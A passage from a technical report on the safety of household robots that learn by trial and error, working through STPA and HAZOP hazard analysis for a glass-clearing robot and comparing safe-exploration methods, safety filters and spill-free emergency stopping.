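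The 3 cm figure becomes a safety requirement for the network, and the maker then applies AMLAS. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The maker would have to show, for example, that the data include tablecloths and evening light, and that the error stayed below 3 cm in tests on separate images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* counts a total of 34 pieces of evidence for one component.

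This is manageable for a frozen network but harder with reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, explains why. The developer writes the reward during the training stage, but the reward also affects what the robot explores and therefore which data it collects. If the penalty for a dropped glass is very high, for instance, the robot may avoid slippery glasses and gather almost no data about them. The data and training stages then overlap, and the developer cannot complete one before starting the other. The paper demonstrates the approach on a delivery vehicle and leaves a trial on a physical robot to future work.

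*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for environments that are complex but known. A family home is only partly known, because the maker can describe the rooms, the chores and the people who live there, but not every visitor or new toy. The safety case therefore also has to cover what the robot does when it meets something outside that description.

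McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that engineers have to supplement existing safety processes for autonomous systems rather than replace them. This seems right for household robots too. But neither AMLAS nor SACE can make up for a poor hazard analysis. If nobody thought of the low shelf, the safety case will omit it, however well it covers other hazards.

### A combination for the example robot

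No single method covers everything. For the example robot, a reasonable combination starts with the ISO checklist and uses STPA for the main analysis. HAZOP's guide words can then help the team look for bad outcomes. The maker should apply FMEA and fault trees to the sensors, brakes, limiter and safety filter, and the SOTIF method to any network that detects children or glass. A team that already knows HAZOP could reasonably use it as the main method instead, although *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes the UML version of HAZOP as demanding in practice because of the diagrams. STPA has the advantage that its control structure can include the maker's training process. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above.

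| Method | Unknown situations | Behaviour that changes | Bystanders who cannot follow instructions | Indirect harm through objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 checklist | Weak: depends on listed hazards | Fair: valid while the limits hold | Fair: covers users and foreseeable misuse | Weak: few prompts |
| FMEA | Weak: depends on known failures | Good for fixed parts, weak for the policy | Weak: starts from parts | Weak: only if a part fails |
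| Fault tree | Weak: the accident must be known | Structure lasts; probabilities for the policy expire | Fair: a person's presence can be an event in the tree | Fair, once someone names the harm |
| HAZOP | Fair: guide words prompt new ideas | Good if the team describes outcomes | Fair: only if the diagrams include them | Good: "other than" and "as well as" prompt for it |
| STPA | Fair: depends on the contexts considered | Good: can include training and updates | Good if named at the start; easily missed otherwise | Fair: the analyst has to include the objects |
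| SOTIF | Good: includes a search for unknown scenarios | Good for batch updates, weak for online learning | Fair: depends on who takes part in trials | Fair: depends on how cluttered the trials are |

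## Working through a hazard analysis for the example robot

This illustrative analysis applies STPA, then HAZOP's guide words, to the example robot as it learns to clear the family's glasses from the table. It does not study a real product. Many of its numbers come from the contact limits for the flat, several of which are assumptions. Other numbers are invented.

### Losses and hazards

According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a loss can involve anything that the people concerned value, so the household has a say in the list. For this flat it has three entries:

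- **L1:** injury to the child or another person
- **L2:** injury to the cat
- **L3:** broken or spilled goods

The next step is to name the hazards. STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than ISO does, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. A glass on the table is not a hazard in this sense, because the robot could not do its job without glasses. The *STPA Handbook* recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, leaving out failures of single parts, and avoiding the word "unsafe", which makes the definition circular.

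| | Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The hand moves faster than the contact limit within reach of a person or the cat | L1, L2 |
| H2 | Glass, a knife or a hot drink is within the child's reach because the robot put it or holds it there | L1, L3 |
| H3 | Something that the robot holds, touches or pulls loses its support or its contents | L1, L2, L3 |
| H4 | The robot traps part of a person or an animal | L1, L2 |
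| H5 | The robot runs a policy that is less cautious than the one its maker approved | L1, L2, L3 |

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint that prevents it. H2, for example, becomes the constraint that the robot must never hold or leave glass within the child's reach. Other constraints apply after a hazard has occurred. If a glass breaks, the robot must notice, stop and call an adult. If the list covered only prevention, the robot might keep clearing the table and drive through the broken glass.

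### Two control loops

The example robot's control structure has two loops. In the fast loop, the policy controls the arm by sending commands to the motors many times a second, and it receives feedback through the next camera images and force readings. In the slow loop, which takes hours, a learning process controls the policy. It decides when the robot tries something new, scores each attempt and changes the policy overnight. The maker and the household have authority over both loops.

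| Controller | Commands | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Sets the reward and the fixed limits; releases and withdraws updates | Logs from the robots; complaints |
| Household | Gives chores; names surfaces for glasses; pauses learning | Whatever people happen to see; messages from the robot |
| Learning process | Starts exploratory attempts; scores them; installs a changed policy | Recordings and scores |
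| Policy | Moves the arm, gripper and base | Camera images, joint positions, forces |

Analysts seldom draw the slow loop. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to learning systems, and their table lists only two that modelled development as well as operation. Their own example, an emergency brake for cars, includes the developer's "incomplete reward function design" among the unsafe control actions. But that brake is trained before it goes into a car, and Senczyszyn and colleagues leave adaptation during use to future work. The maker of a robot that learns in the flat therefore has to extend these examples.

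Drawing the structure can expose flaws before the analysis begins. The *STPA Handbook* mentions controllers that lack the feedback they need and controllers that can give conflicting commands, and the example robot has both problems. The household can pause learning but can't tell whether the robot is practising or just working. The owner may also name the low shelf as a place for glasses when the maker's limits forbid it. The robot therefore needs a visible signal during practice, and the maker's limits have to override the owner's instructions.

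### Ten unsafe control actions

Each entry in the next table names a controller, a command, how the command goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses the same four kinds of error for advanced AI systems, and leaves out causes and safeguards at this stage. The robot's speed limiter should prevent the fast movement near the child in the first entry, but the entry stays in the table under this rule because the limiter might fail.

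The context has to describe the true situation in the room, such as "while the child is near the table." "When the robot wrongly registers the room as empty" is a cause, and an analyst who writes it here will probably overlook other causes later.

| | Controller and command | Error | Context | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Policy moves the hand at 0.3 m/s | Given | The child is within the arm's reach | H1 |
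| U2 | Policy stops the hand | Not given | The child comes within 1 m while the hand carries a plate | H1 |
| U3 | Policy opens the gripper | Too early | The glass does not yet rest on the surface | H3 |
| U4 | Policy opens the gripper | Given | The glass stands on a surface that the child can reach | H2 |
| U5 | Policy moves a lamp aside | Continued too long | The lamp's cord has begun to pull a pitcher | H3 |
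| U6 | Policy starts the wheels | Given | The cat is asleep against the base | H4 |
| U7 | Learning process starts an exploratory lift of a glass | Given | The child is near the table | H2, H3 |
| U8 | Learning process gives full reward for a fast grab | Given | The grab succeeded by luck, and the hand passed close to the cat | H5 |
| U9 | Learning process installs an update | Given | The new policy no longer slows down near the child, as the old one had learned to do | H1, H5 |
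| U10 | Maker withdraws an update | Too late | The robots' logs already show more unexpected contacts | H5 |

Omitting a command can be dangerous, and so can carrying it out too abruptly. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3° and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted only 5.3°. A child running at 1.5 m/s covers another 21 cm in the extra 0.14 seconds, so if the robot has to begin stopping at 1 m with a plate, it should begin at about 1.25 m with an open drink.

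The lucky grab (U8) is a problem because a few successes are weak evidence that a movement is safe. A grab that breaks the glass one time in five will still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so the learning process may give it a perfect score after five attempts.

### A child hidden behind a chair

The analyst must now explain how each unsafe control action could occur. The *STPA Handbook* recommends writing a complete scenario because a list of causes, such as "camera failure", doesn't show how several ordinary circumstances combine.

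The exploratory lift near the child (U7) could happen as follows. The robot is due to practise a new grip on a wine glass while the two-year-old is crouching behind a dining chair. The detection network correctly finds no child in the camera image, but the software records the room as empty. The learning process starts the lift, the grip slips, and the glass breaks beside the child.

The software has treated "no child seen" as "no child present", even though no component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* describes a similar error in an aircraft's automatic brakes. During a skid, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero, and the controller registers the moving plane as stationary. Tsai and colleagues recommend treating unresolved facts as unknown rather than safe. Under this rule, the example robot treats any floor it cannot see as occupied.

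How much floor it has to see depends on how quickly it can put the glass down. Suppose it needs half a second to detect the child and stop, and then lowers the glass from height $h$ at 0.07 m/s, the speed limit when a child is in the room. A child running at 1.5 m/s meanwhile covers

$$d = 1.5\left(0.5+\frac{h}{0.07}\right)\ \text{metres}.$$

A 15 cm lift needs 4 m of clear floor around the robot, more than many dining rooms allow, while a 5 cm lift needs 1.8 m. The robot must therefore keep exploratory lifts of glass to 5 cm or less, and start one only when it can see all the floor within 2 m and finds it empty. The glass will then be back on the table before the child arrives, which is no worse than where the family left it. A maker may well go further and forbid practice whenever the child is awake.

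To test the requirement, an assessor can put a child-sized dummy behind each chair, under the table and behind the door, and check that the robot refuses to start. In this robot's fault tree, the camera network is assumed to miss the child once in 1,000 times. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 correct refusals in a row, so the assessor would have to run most of the trials on recorded or simulated images.

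If the robot practises only when no child is near, the remedy has a side effect, because the practice data contain no examples of slowing down for a child. Further training may then weaken that habit, since nothing in the data rewards it, and so produce the update that undoes a learned caution (U9). The maker therefore also needs a fixed set of test scenes with a child in them, and each new policy must slow down in every scene before it replaces the old one. With 60 varied scenes, the test has about a 95% chance of catching a new policy that fails to slow down in 5% of such situations.

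### A reward that leaves out the cat

Suppose the robot earns one point for each glass it delivers to the kitchen intact and loses points for each one it breaks. A trip takes 60 seconds. The cat is asleep on a chair by the table, and a path close to the cat saves six seconds, a tenth of a trip, which is worth 0.1 points. On that path, the robot's hand brushes the cat once in a hundred passes. Touching the cat doesn't change the score, so the robot learns to take the shorter path.

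The obvious correction is a penalty for touching the cat. It makes the longer path worthwhile only if

$$p\,q\,c > g,$$

where $p$ is the chance of contact on each pass, $q$ the share of contacts that the robot notices, $c$ the penalty and $g$ the gain from the shorter path. If the robot notices one contact in five, the penalty has to exceed 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.2) = 50 points. Brushing against the cat once would have to cost as much as fifty glasses earn, and the maker knows neither $p$ nor $q$ in advance.

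A penalty is still useful, but the cat's safety cannot depend on it. The robot must stay within the speed limit near the cat even when going faster would earn it more reward.

Before any learning starts, the maker can test the reward by making pairs of recordings that differ only in whether the hand touches a dummy cat, then calculating the score for each recording. The recording with contact must score lower in every pair, and the reward described above would fail this test on the first pair.

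It also helps to score caution separately from success, because a few extra glasses could hide a drop in caution in a total score. Senczyszyn and colleagues assessed their drone's obstacle avoidance with a separate penalty that rose from 0 at 0.25 m to 5 at contact. The robot's maker could use the same scale for the cat, starting at 20 cm, and reject any new policy that scores worse on it than the old one.

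### A cord between a lamp and a pitcher

The last scenario adapts Tsai and colleagues' snagged lamp cord example to the dining table. As the robot moves a small lamp aside to reach the glasses, the lamp's cord catches the handle of a glass pitcher and pulls it off the table.

The cause may be that the robot did not detect that the cord runs through the handle, or that it detected this but wrongly predicted how the pitcher would move. Looking again from another angle helps only in the first case, while limiting the robot's force helps in both.

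An empty pitcher that weighs 0.8 kg, on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3, starts to slide at a sideways pull of

$$0.3\times 0.8\times 9.8\approx 2.4\ \text{N}.$$

Accelerating a 1 kg lamp at the permitted 0.5 m/s² takes only 0.5 N. The robot should therefore stop if it measures a pull more than 1 N above what the lamp alone would produce. If stopping takes 0.2 seconds, the hand travels another 1.4 cm at 0.07 m/s but another 6 cm at 0.3 m/s, so the robot should also move such objects at the lower speed.

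The maker could instead forbid the robot to move anything with a cord. That rule is simpler and probably sensible, but unlike the limit on force, it does not cover a placemat under a pitcher or a tablecloth caught in the gripper.

Tsai and colleagues propose a paired test. The assessor makes the same request twice, with the lamp and pitcher in the same positions, and changes only the route of the cord. When the cord lies free, the robot should move the lamp. When the cord runs through the pitcher's handle, the robot should look again, ask for help or stop, and the pitcher should move no more than 2 cm. In a third run, the assessor hides the handle from the camera, and the robot should act as if the cord were caught.

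### Guide words for lifting a glass

The lift is meant to end with one empty glass 15 cm above the table, upright, unbroken and alone in the gripper, without anyone touching it. The guide words come from the list that Guiochet adapted from the IEC's HAZOP standard.

| Guide word | Deviation | Requirement it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No | The glass sticks to a wet table, and the robot pulls harder | Stop at 2 N above the glass's weight |
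| More | The gripper presses with more than 10 N and breaks the glass | None: the grip limit covers it |
| Less | The gripper presses with less than 6 N, and the glass slips | None: the lower grip limit covers it |
| As well as | A coaster comes up with the glass and drops, or there is still wine in it | Set it down if the load is over 20 g heavier than expected |
| Part of | The battery runs out halfway | Start no lift without enough charge to finish it and set the glass down |
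| Reverse | The hand presses the glass down onto the table | Limit the downward force to 10 N |
| Other than | The "glass" is a holder with a burning candle | Lift nothing hotter than 45 °C |
| Early | Somebody still has a hand on the glass | Check for hands immediately before the gripper closes |
| Late | Somebody takes hold of the glass after the gripper has closed | Let the arm yield, resisting with at most 10 N |

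The candle is the most serious addition. The STPA table is based on the assumption that the policy recognises a glass, so none of its entries covers the candle. Guiochet's study of the robotic walker found a similar battery problem, in which the robot starts helping a patient stand without enough charge. *Physical AI* describes a case like the one under "early", in which a grasp planned from an outdated position becomes unsafe when a hand enters the workspace.

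The "late" case exposes a conflict. The gripper should let go if an adult takes hold of the glass, but if the toddler does, letting go is the worst response, and the entry about surfaces within the child's reach (U4) forbids it. Until the robot can reliably tell the two apart, its arm should follow the pull gently while its gripper stays closed, and the adult can use a release button.

An analyst could save time by using fewer guide words. When Guiochet's laboratory applied the guide words to the conditions for a factory robot's tasks, "other than" gave a meaningful deviation in all 95 cases, but "late" did so in only 3 of 39. Stefanakos and colleagues use five words: omission, commission, early, late and value. However, none of those five leads to the coaster under the glass as directly as "as well as" does.

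*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the same words to learning at three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle and the inside of the model. For the step "score the attempt", "late" points to a harm that happens after scoring. The robot puts a glass on the low shelf and earns its point, and an hour later the toddler finds the glass. The score should therefore stay provisional for a day so the household can report what happened next.

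### The resulting requirements

An asterisk marks a number chosen purely for illustration. The other numbers follow from the contact limits or from the calculations above.

| Requirement | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hand speed at most 0.07 m/s with a child in the room or the cat within reach | Command full speed beside dummies | U1, U8 |
| A hand carrying something hard begins to stop with the child 1 m away, or 1.25 m with an open drink | Move a dummy towards it at 1.5 m/s | U2 |
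| The gripper releases glass only when a permitted surface bears its weight | Order the robot to use the low shelf | U3, U4 |
| The robot stops at an unexplained pull of 1 N | Paired test with the cord free and caught | U5 |
| The wheels stay still while anything touches the base | Dummy tail in several positions | U6 |
| Exploratory lifts of glass go no higher than 5 cm, with all floor within 2 m visible and empty | Dummy behind each chair | U7 |
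| A new grip enters normal use only after 300 successes in a row | Inspect the practice log | U8 |
| Contact with the cat always lowers the reward | Paired recordings | U8 |
| A new policy slows down in all 60 scenes with a child | Run the scenes before installation | U9 |
| The maker withdraws an update within 24 hours* of a rise in unexpected contacts | Insert false contacts into the logs | U10 |
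| After a breakage, the robot stops and calls an adult within 5 seconds* | Break a glass in the laboratory | H3 |
| No lift if the object is over 45 °C*, or if the battery cannot finish the lift | Lit candle; nearly empty battery | HAZOP |
| The robot sets down a load over 20 g* heavier than expected | Coaster stuck to a wet glass | HAZOP |

The figure of 300 successes comes from the earlier calculation for a failure rate below 1%. *Physical AI* recommends that the record of each hazard also list the signals that could reveal it. For the cord, the signal would be a sideways force on the hand, which the robot can log even when the pitcher stays on the table. *Physical AI* also cautions that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model, so the maker should expect to add rows.

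### Mistakes to look for in an analysis

Because parents do watch their children, an analyst can easily assume supervision. The analyst may then leave out a row because "a parent would step in", or write a requirement for the parent instead of the robot. A toddler one metre from a broken glass can reach it in 0.7 seconds, sooner than most adults could cross the room. To check for this assumption, a reviewer can remove the parents from the analysis and see which hazards have no protection left. Stefanakos and colleagues similarly revised their robot's requirements so that safety would depend less on people acting at the right time.

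Treating the cat as an obstacle is a harder mistake to notice, because the robot still tries to avoid it. ISO 13482 distinguishes safety-related objects, such as the cat, from safety-related obstacles, which can cause harm if the robot runs into them. A robot may pass 3 cm from a chair leg, which is an obstacle, but a sleeping cat needs more clearance because it may wake up and stretch. The mistake shows when the cat has the same clearance as the furniture, when the tests use a cardboard box instead of a soft dummy with a tail, or when no requirement traces back to L2.

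If the analyst has considered only direct contact, almost every row will contain a verb such as "hits", "squeezes" or "runs over". At least four of the ten unsafe control actions in the table can hurt someone the robot never touches. A reviewer can check for missed indirect hazards by asking, for each object the robot moves, what is in it, what stands on it, what is attached to it, and who can reach it afterwards. For example, asking what is attached to the lamp leads to the cord, and asking who can reach the wine glass afterwards leads to the low shelf.

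## Keeping trial and error inside the limits

While the example robot practises, its policy will propose grips and paths that nobody has tried, and some part of the system has to keep them within the limits. Engineers can give the learning algorithm a budget for harm, or they can leave the algorithm unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the motors. Makers may call either approach "safe exploration", but the two provide very different guarantees.

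### A budget for expected harm

Most research on safe exploration starts from the *constrained Markov decision process*. The learner receives a reward for success, as usual, and also a cost for each harmful event. It has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total cost of an attempt within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

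For a robot that practises with glasses, the cost could be 1 for a breakage and 0 otherwise. Setting a budget for this cost avoids the problem in the cat example, where a penalty worked only if the maker guessed the right size for the penalty. No number of delivered glasses can make up for too many broken ones.

However, the budget limits only the average. If $d$ is 0.01 breakages per attempt and the robot makes 50 attempts a day, it may break one glass every two days and still comply. At that rate, it will break two or more on about one day in eleven. It would also comply if one attempt in a hundred involved a thin crystal glass and it broke all of those but no others. An owner who accepts one broken glass a month needs a budget of 1/1,500, or about 0.0007 breakages per attempt.

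A budget of this kind is almost useless for injuries. Under the target of 0.1 injuries per million robot-hours, a one-minute attempt may cause 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ injuries on average. At that rate, ten thousand robots making 50 attempts a day each would cause one injury in about three years, so no robot can learn from its own experience whether it is within the budget. The robot also has to detect the events that the budget limits. If it detects one contact with the cat in five, a budget of 0.01 detected contacts permits 0.05 real ones.

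A common solution is a *primal-dual* method, which maximises $J_r-\lambda(J_c-d)$, raising the penalty λ while the cost is over budget and lowering it while the cost is under. The method finds the right penalty automatically, but only by going over budget during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms for constrained problems are safe only once training has converged. Suppose the robot starts by breaking 10% of the glasses and improves steadily to 1% over ten days. It will break about 28 glasses in 500 attempts, although the budget allowed five, and its final policy will still pass the test. An assessor should therefore ask whether the limit held throughout training or only at the end.

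### Staying within the budget from the first attempt

To stay within its budget from the start, a learner has to predict how much of that budget an untried action would use. Early methods did this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ for each untried action and a standard deviation σ that grows with the distance from existing data. With high probability, the true value lies within μ ± βσ, where β sets how cautious the learner is. The learner tries an action only if the worst value in that range is acceptable.

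Suppose a glass is allowed to slip at most 4 mm in the gripper. After trials at grip forces of 9 and 10 N, the model predicts a slip of 2 ± 1 mm at 8 N and 3 ± 2 mm at 7 N. The robot may try 8 N but not 7 N, where the slip could reach 5 mm. If the trial at 8 N narrows the prediction for 7 N to 3 ± 0.8 mm, the robot may try 7 N next.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to safe Bayesian optimisation, which dates from 2015. That method worked on real machines but could tune only a few parameters, and it typically ignored how one action affects the next. An extension from 2017 handled sequences of actions, but someone had to reset the system manually after every time step. Gaussian processes also need about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as much data.

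Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, for example one trained in a simulator. It also learns a model of how the world responds, using several neural networks whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Before each action, it checks that

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The first term is the cost of the attempt so far. $Q$ is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the attempt. γ, a number just below 1, gives later costs less weight. If the sum is below the budget, the robot explores. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy.

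For example, a robot with a budget of 0.01 might try a new grip on a glass. The model estimates a 0.004 chance of breakage and adds 0.003 because the robot has little experience with the grip. The total of 0.007 is within the budget, so the robot closes its gripper. When the glass begins to slip, the two figures rise to 0.009 and 0.005. Their total of 0.014 exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over. The glass may still break, since the guarantee applies only to the average.

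The robot trains mostly inside its learned model. An attempt in the model ends whenever the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the robot receives only the reward that policy would have earned. This teaches the robot to do better without triggering a takeover. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the learner kept running up high costs because it got no signal that the cautious policy had stepped in. The same could happen with a speed limiter. A policy that gets no signal when the limiter acts has no incentive to stop relying on it, and some limiters are only as reliable as assessed if they act rarely.

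Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof relies on several assumptions that are hard to satisfy in a home:

- The cautious policy has to be within the budget under every model of the world that is plausible at the start. The familiar wine-glass grip that drops one glass in ten could not meet a budget of 0.01, so the proof would not apply to it.
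- The outcome has to change smoothly with the action, at a rate with a known upper bound. This is a poor description of a glass at a table's edge, where a millimetre can decide whether it falls.
- The model's estimates of its own uncertainty have to be right.

Even then, δ matters in a large fleet. If it is 5% for each robot, the guarantee could fail in 500 of 10,000 homes.

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, draws a set of possible models of the world and lets a policy run only if its expected safety penalty stays within a slightly tightened limit in all of them. The policy is then safe in reality if at least one model is close enough to the truth. The weak point is the number of models this may take. If one random model in a thousand is close enough, about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of including one, though Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in their experiments.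 SBSRL also requires each policy to visit situations in which the models' predictions are still uncertain. Exploration ends when no safe policy can do so, which gives a maker a principled point at which to stop practice.

### From a race car to a dining table

Both groups tested their algorithms on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres, and its controller ran 60 times a second. In five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and kept within its budget throughout. Vignola and colleagues first gave SBSRL 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes each, it also improved on its starting policy and stayed within its budget. A version that used the average prediction instead of checking every model had higher collision penalties.

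These results are encouraging because the car was a real machine and learned as it drove, but they are far from showing that a robot can learn safely beside a toddler. The cost was based on the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, and SBSRL's budget allowed minor contacts. The car also got its position from a motion-capture system, which a flat doesn't have. Even if none of SBSRL's 225 episodes had gone over budget, that would only suggest a failure rate below about 1.3%. Vignola and colleagues also state that their theorems apply to Gaussian processes and don't cover the neural-network version they ran on the car.

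Both papers leave open two problems that must be solved for household robots. The first is guaranteeing limits on particular states, such as "the hand is never within 25 cm of the child", instead of on an accumulated cost. The second is learning without resets.

### Filters between the policy and the motors

A safety filter enforces limits at every time step, whatever the policy has learned. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) write such a limit as $k(s)\le 0$. If the robot's hand must stay at least a distance $D$ from a person, then $k(s)=D-x$, where $x$ is the current distance between them.

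It would be too late to act when $x$ reaches $D$, because the hand needs time to stop. A *control barrier function* therefore limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. If the hand moves towards the person at speed $v$ and the person moves towards the hand at speed $w$, the filter requires

$$v+w\le\alpha\,(x-D).$$

The permitted closing speed shrinks with the remaining gap and is zero at the boundary. As long as the inequality holds, the gap can shrink but never quite close. The example robot takes half a second to detect someone and stop, so a suitable value for α is 2 per second, which means that the hand is always at least half a second from the boundary at its current closing speed. With $D$ = 0.25 m, the hand's speed limit is

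$$v\le 2\,(x-0.25)-w.$$

If an adult is standing still 35 cm away, the hand may approach at 0.2 m/s. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 0.3 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s and does not change sideways movement. If a child is running towards the hand at 1.5 m/s, the hand must have stopped by the time the child is 1 m away, which agrees with the limit for a robot carrying something hard.

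At 0.5 m, the formula gives −1.0 m/s. The hand would have to retreat faster than any of its speed limits allow, so no permitted action satisfies the inequality. The filter therefore guarantees only that the robot won't close the gap by itself. The child can still run into the hand, and then only the hand's low speed and padding reduce the harm.

Filters can also hinder learning. Magliano and colleagues modified ATACOM, a filter already used to help fine-tune a real air-hockey robot. Near a boundary, the original filter damped movements away from danger as well as towards it, which made it hard for a robot to move away. The new version damps only movements towards the boundary, and robots learned considerably faster with it in simulation. It keeps ATACOM's safety guarantee, which assumes a perfect model of the robot and of the limits. In many practical cases, the guarantee also requires the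 robot to have at least as many independent ways to move as there are active limits. An arm with six joints could break that condition if it were close to a child, a table top and five glasses at once.

A *predictive filter* checks further ahead. It keeps a backup plan ready and allows an action only if the plan will still work afterwards. Before the example robot lifts a glass another centimetre, the filter could check that the robot would still have time to return it to the table before a child arrives from the nearest part of the floor it can't see. The rule that limits exploratory lifts to 5 cm comes from the same calculation, done once in advance. Doing the calculation continuously would permit higher lifts in a large, empty room, but the robot would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

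For decisions such as whether to open the gripper, engineers can use *shielding*, which removes forbidden actions from the policy's options. A shield can prevent the gripper from releasing a glass over any surface not on the permitted list. It can also apply rules that depend on earlier events. Tsai and colleagues describe Safety Chip, a system that tracks rules about the order of events and rejects high-level actions that would break them. Such a rule could prevent a robot that has broken a glass from lifting another until an adult has confirmed that the floor is clean. Safety Chip relies on its information about the world being correct.

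| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual learning | Average cost | After training converges | The robot notices every cost |
| SOOPER | Average cost | In every episode, with high probability | A safe starting policy, smooth physics, sound uncertainty estimates |
| SBSRL | Average cost | In every episode, with high probability, for the Gaussian-process version | A safe starting policy and enough sampled models |
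| Control barrier function | The robot's state | At every moment | Accurate sensing and model; some permitted action exists |
| Predictive filter | The robot's state | At every moment | A backup plan that works with the current load |
| Shield | Which actions the policy may choose | At every decision | Correct rules and correct facts |

The methods work well together. A filter can enforce the hard limits on speed and distance. No filter can prevent every broken glass, but a budget keeps the number low.

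### How laboratories limit real robots

Researchers who train real robot arms by trial and error often use simpler methods. In Xiao and colleagues' laboratory, crossing a motion limit ends the attempt. The coding agents there can rewrite the learning algorithm, but they can't change the limits, the success check or the reset once these are final. The drawback is that the agents have to build all three again for each task, with human feedback.

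*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the robot near a path a person has demonstrated once. If the hand strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the path, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm. If the hand gets stuck near the object, the robot returns to a recovery point chosen beforehand and replays part of the demonstration. On tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and hanging up a spoon, the policies succeeded in all 50 test attempts after 8 to 35 minutes of training.

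The corrections keep the robot from hitting obstacles only because the demonstrated path avoids them. If a toddler puts a hand in that path, the correction will push the robot's arm towards the hand. Liu and colleagues also turn the corrections off once the policy can manage without them, so that it can improve on the demonstration. This makes sense in a laboratory, where the main purpose is faster learning, but a limit that protects people in a home has to stay on.

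All of these methods need a prepared scene, where the plug and socket are where the researchers put them, nothing else moves, and a failed attempt damages nothing. Even careful preparation doesn't make the physical world fully predictable. Xiao and colleagues asked three coding agents to push a T-shaped block into place. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

The maker of the example robot can prepare a small part of the flat in the same way. The robot could practise over a marked mat on the kitchen worktop, with one glass at a time and nothing else within the arm's reach. A 5 cm lift needs almost no resetting, because setting the glass down restores the scene. This would be safer, but the robot would learn less of what clearing a table requires, because it would practise gripping the household's glasses without having to reach between a jug and a candle for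 them.

### Stopping with a full cup

When a filter blocks an action, the robot has to do something else, and stopping abruptly is often the wrong choice. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested a gentler emergency stop on an arm carrying water in a cylinder 8 cm across. Their controller models the water as a pendulum. Twenty times a second, it plans the next two seconds of braking so that the arm slows as fast as possible while the water's surface tilts by no more than 5° relative to the container. They compared it with a controller that brakes just as smoothly but ignores the water.

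| Water 10 cm deep | Time to stop | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|
| First stopping point, water ignored | 0.72 s | 21.3° |
| First stopping point, water modelled | 0.98 s | 5.3° |
| Second stopping point, water ignored | 0.69 s | 8.3° |
| Second stopping point, water modelled | 0.70 s | 5.0° |

In a container this wide, a tilt of 21.3° raises the water by 16 mm at the edge, and a tilt of 5.3° raises it by 4 mm. A mug filled to 1 cm below the rim would therefore spill in the faster stop at the first point but not in the slower one. At the second point, where the arm was moving differently, the gentler stop took almost no extra time.

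The hazard analysis set the stopping distance for an open drink at 1.25 m from a child. It used Tsai and colleagues' figures from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the abrupt stop, which spilled, took 0.73 seconds and the gentler one took 0.87. The newer measurements show that this distance is too short. At the least favourable of three water levels, the gentle stop took 0.36 seconds longer than the abrupt one. A running child covers 54 cm in that time, so the distance should be about 1.55 m.

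The method assumes that the arm may move in any direction while it brakes, so in a kitchen the arm might swing towards someone else. The method also needs a container with a simple shape, which many mugs don't have. When Hynninen and Kyrki gave the controller a pendulum 50% too long, the water tilted by 7.7°. A maker can allow for such errors by leaving more room below the rim.

The right fallback therefore depends on what the robot is doing. These are reasonable choices for the example robot:

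| Situation | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Empty hand | Stop and hold still |
| Glass up to 5 cm above a permitted surface | Lower it at 0.07 m/s, which takes 0.7 seconds |
| Open drink | Brake within the tilt limit, hold the cup level, and set it down on a permitted surface when the way is clear |
| Hand pressing on a person | Yield to the push and keep the gripper closed |
| Power failure | Brakes hold the arm; the gripper stays closed without power |

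The maker has to test each fallback with the heaviest and fullest load the robot may carry.

### Hazards that depend on context

Tsai and colleagues set two conditions that a robot's protection has to meet at every moment. The limits must be right for the situation, which they call *protection validity*, and the robot must still be able to obey them, which they call *protection viability*. When the child is running and only half a metre away, the distance limit is valid, but the robot can no longer obey it. When the robot carries a full mug that it takes for an empty one, it is following the wrong limits, even though it can easily obey them.

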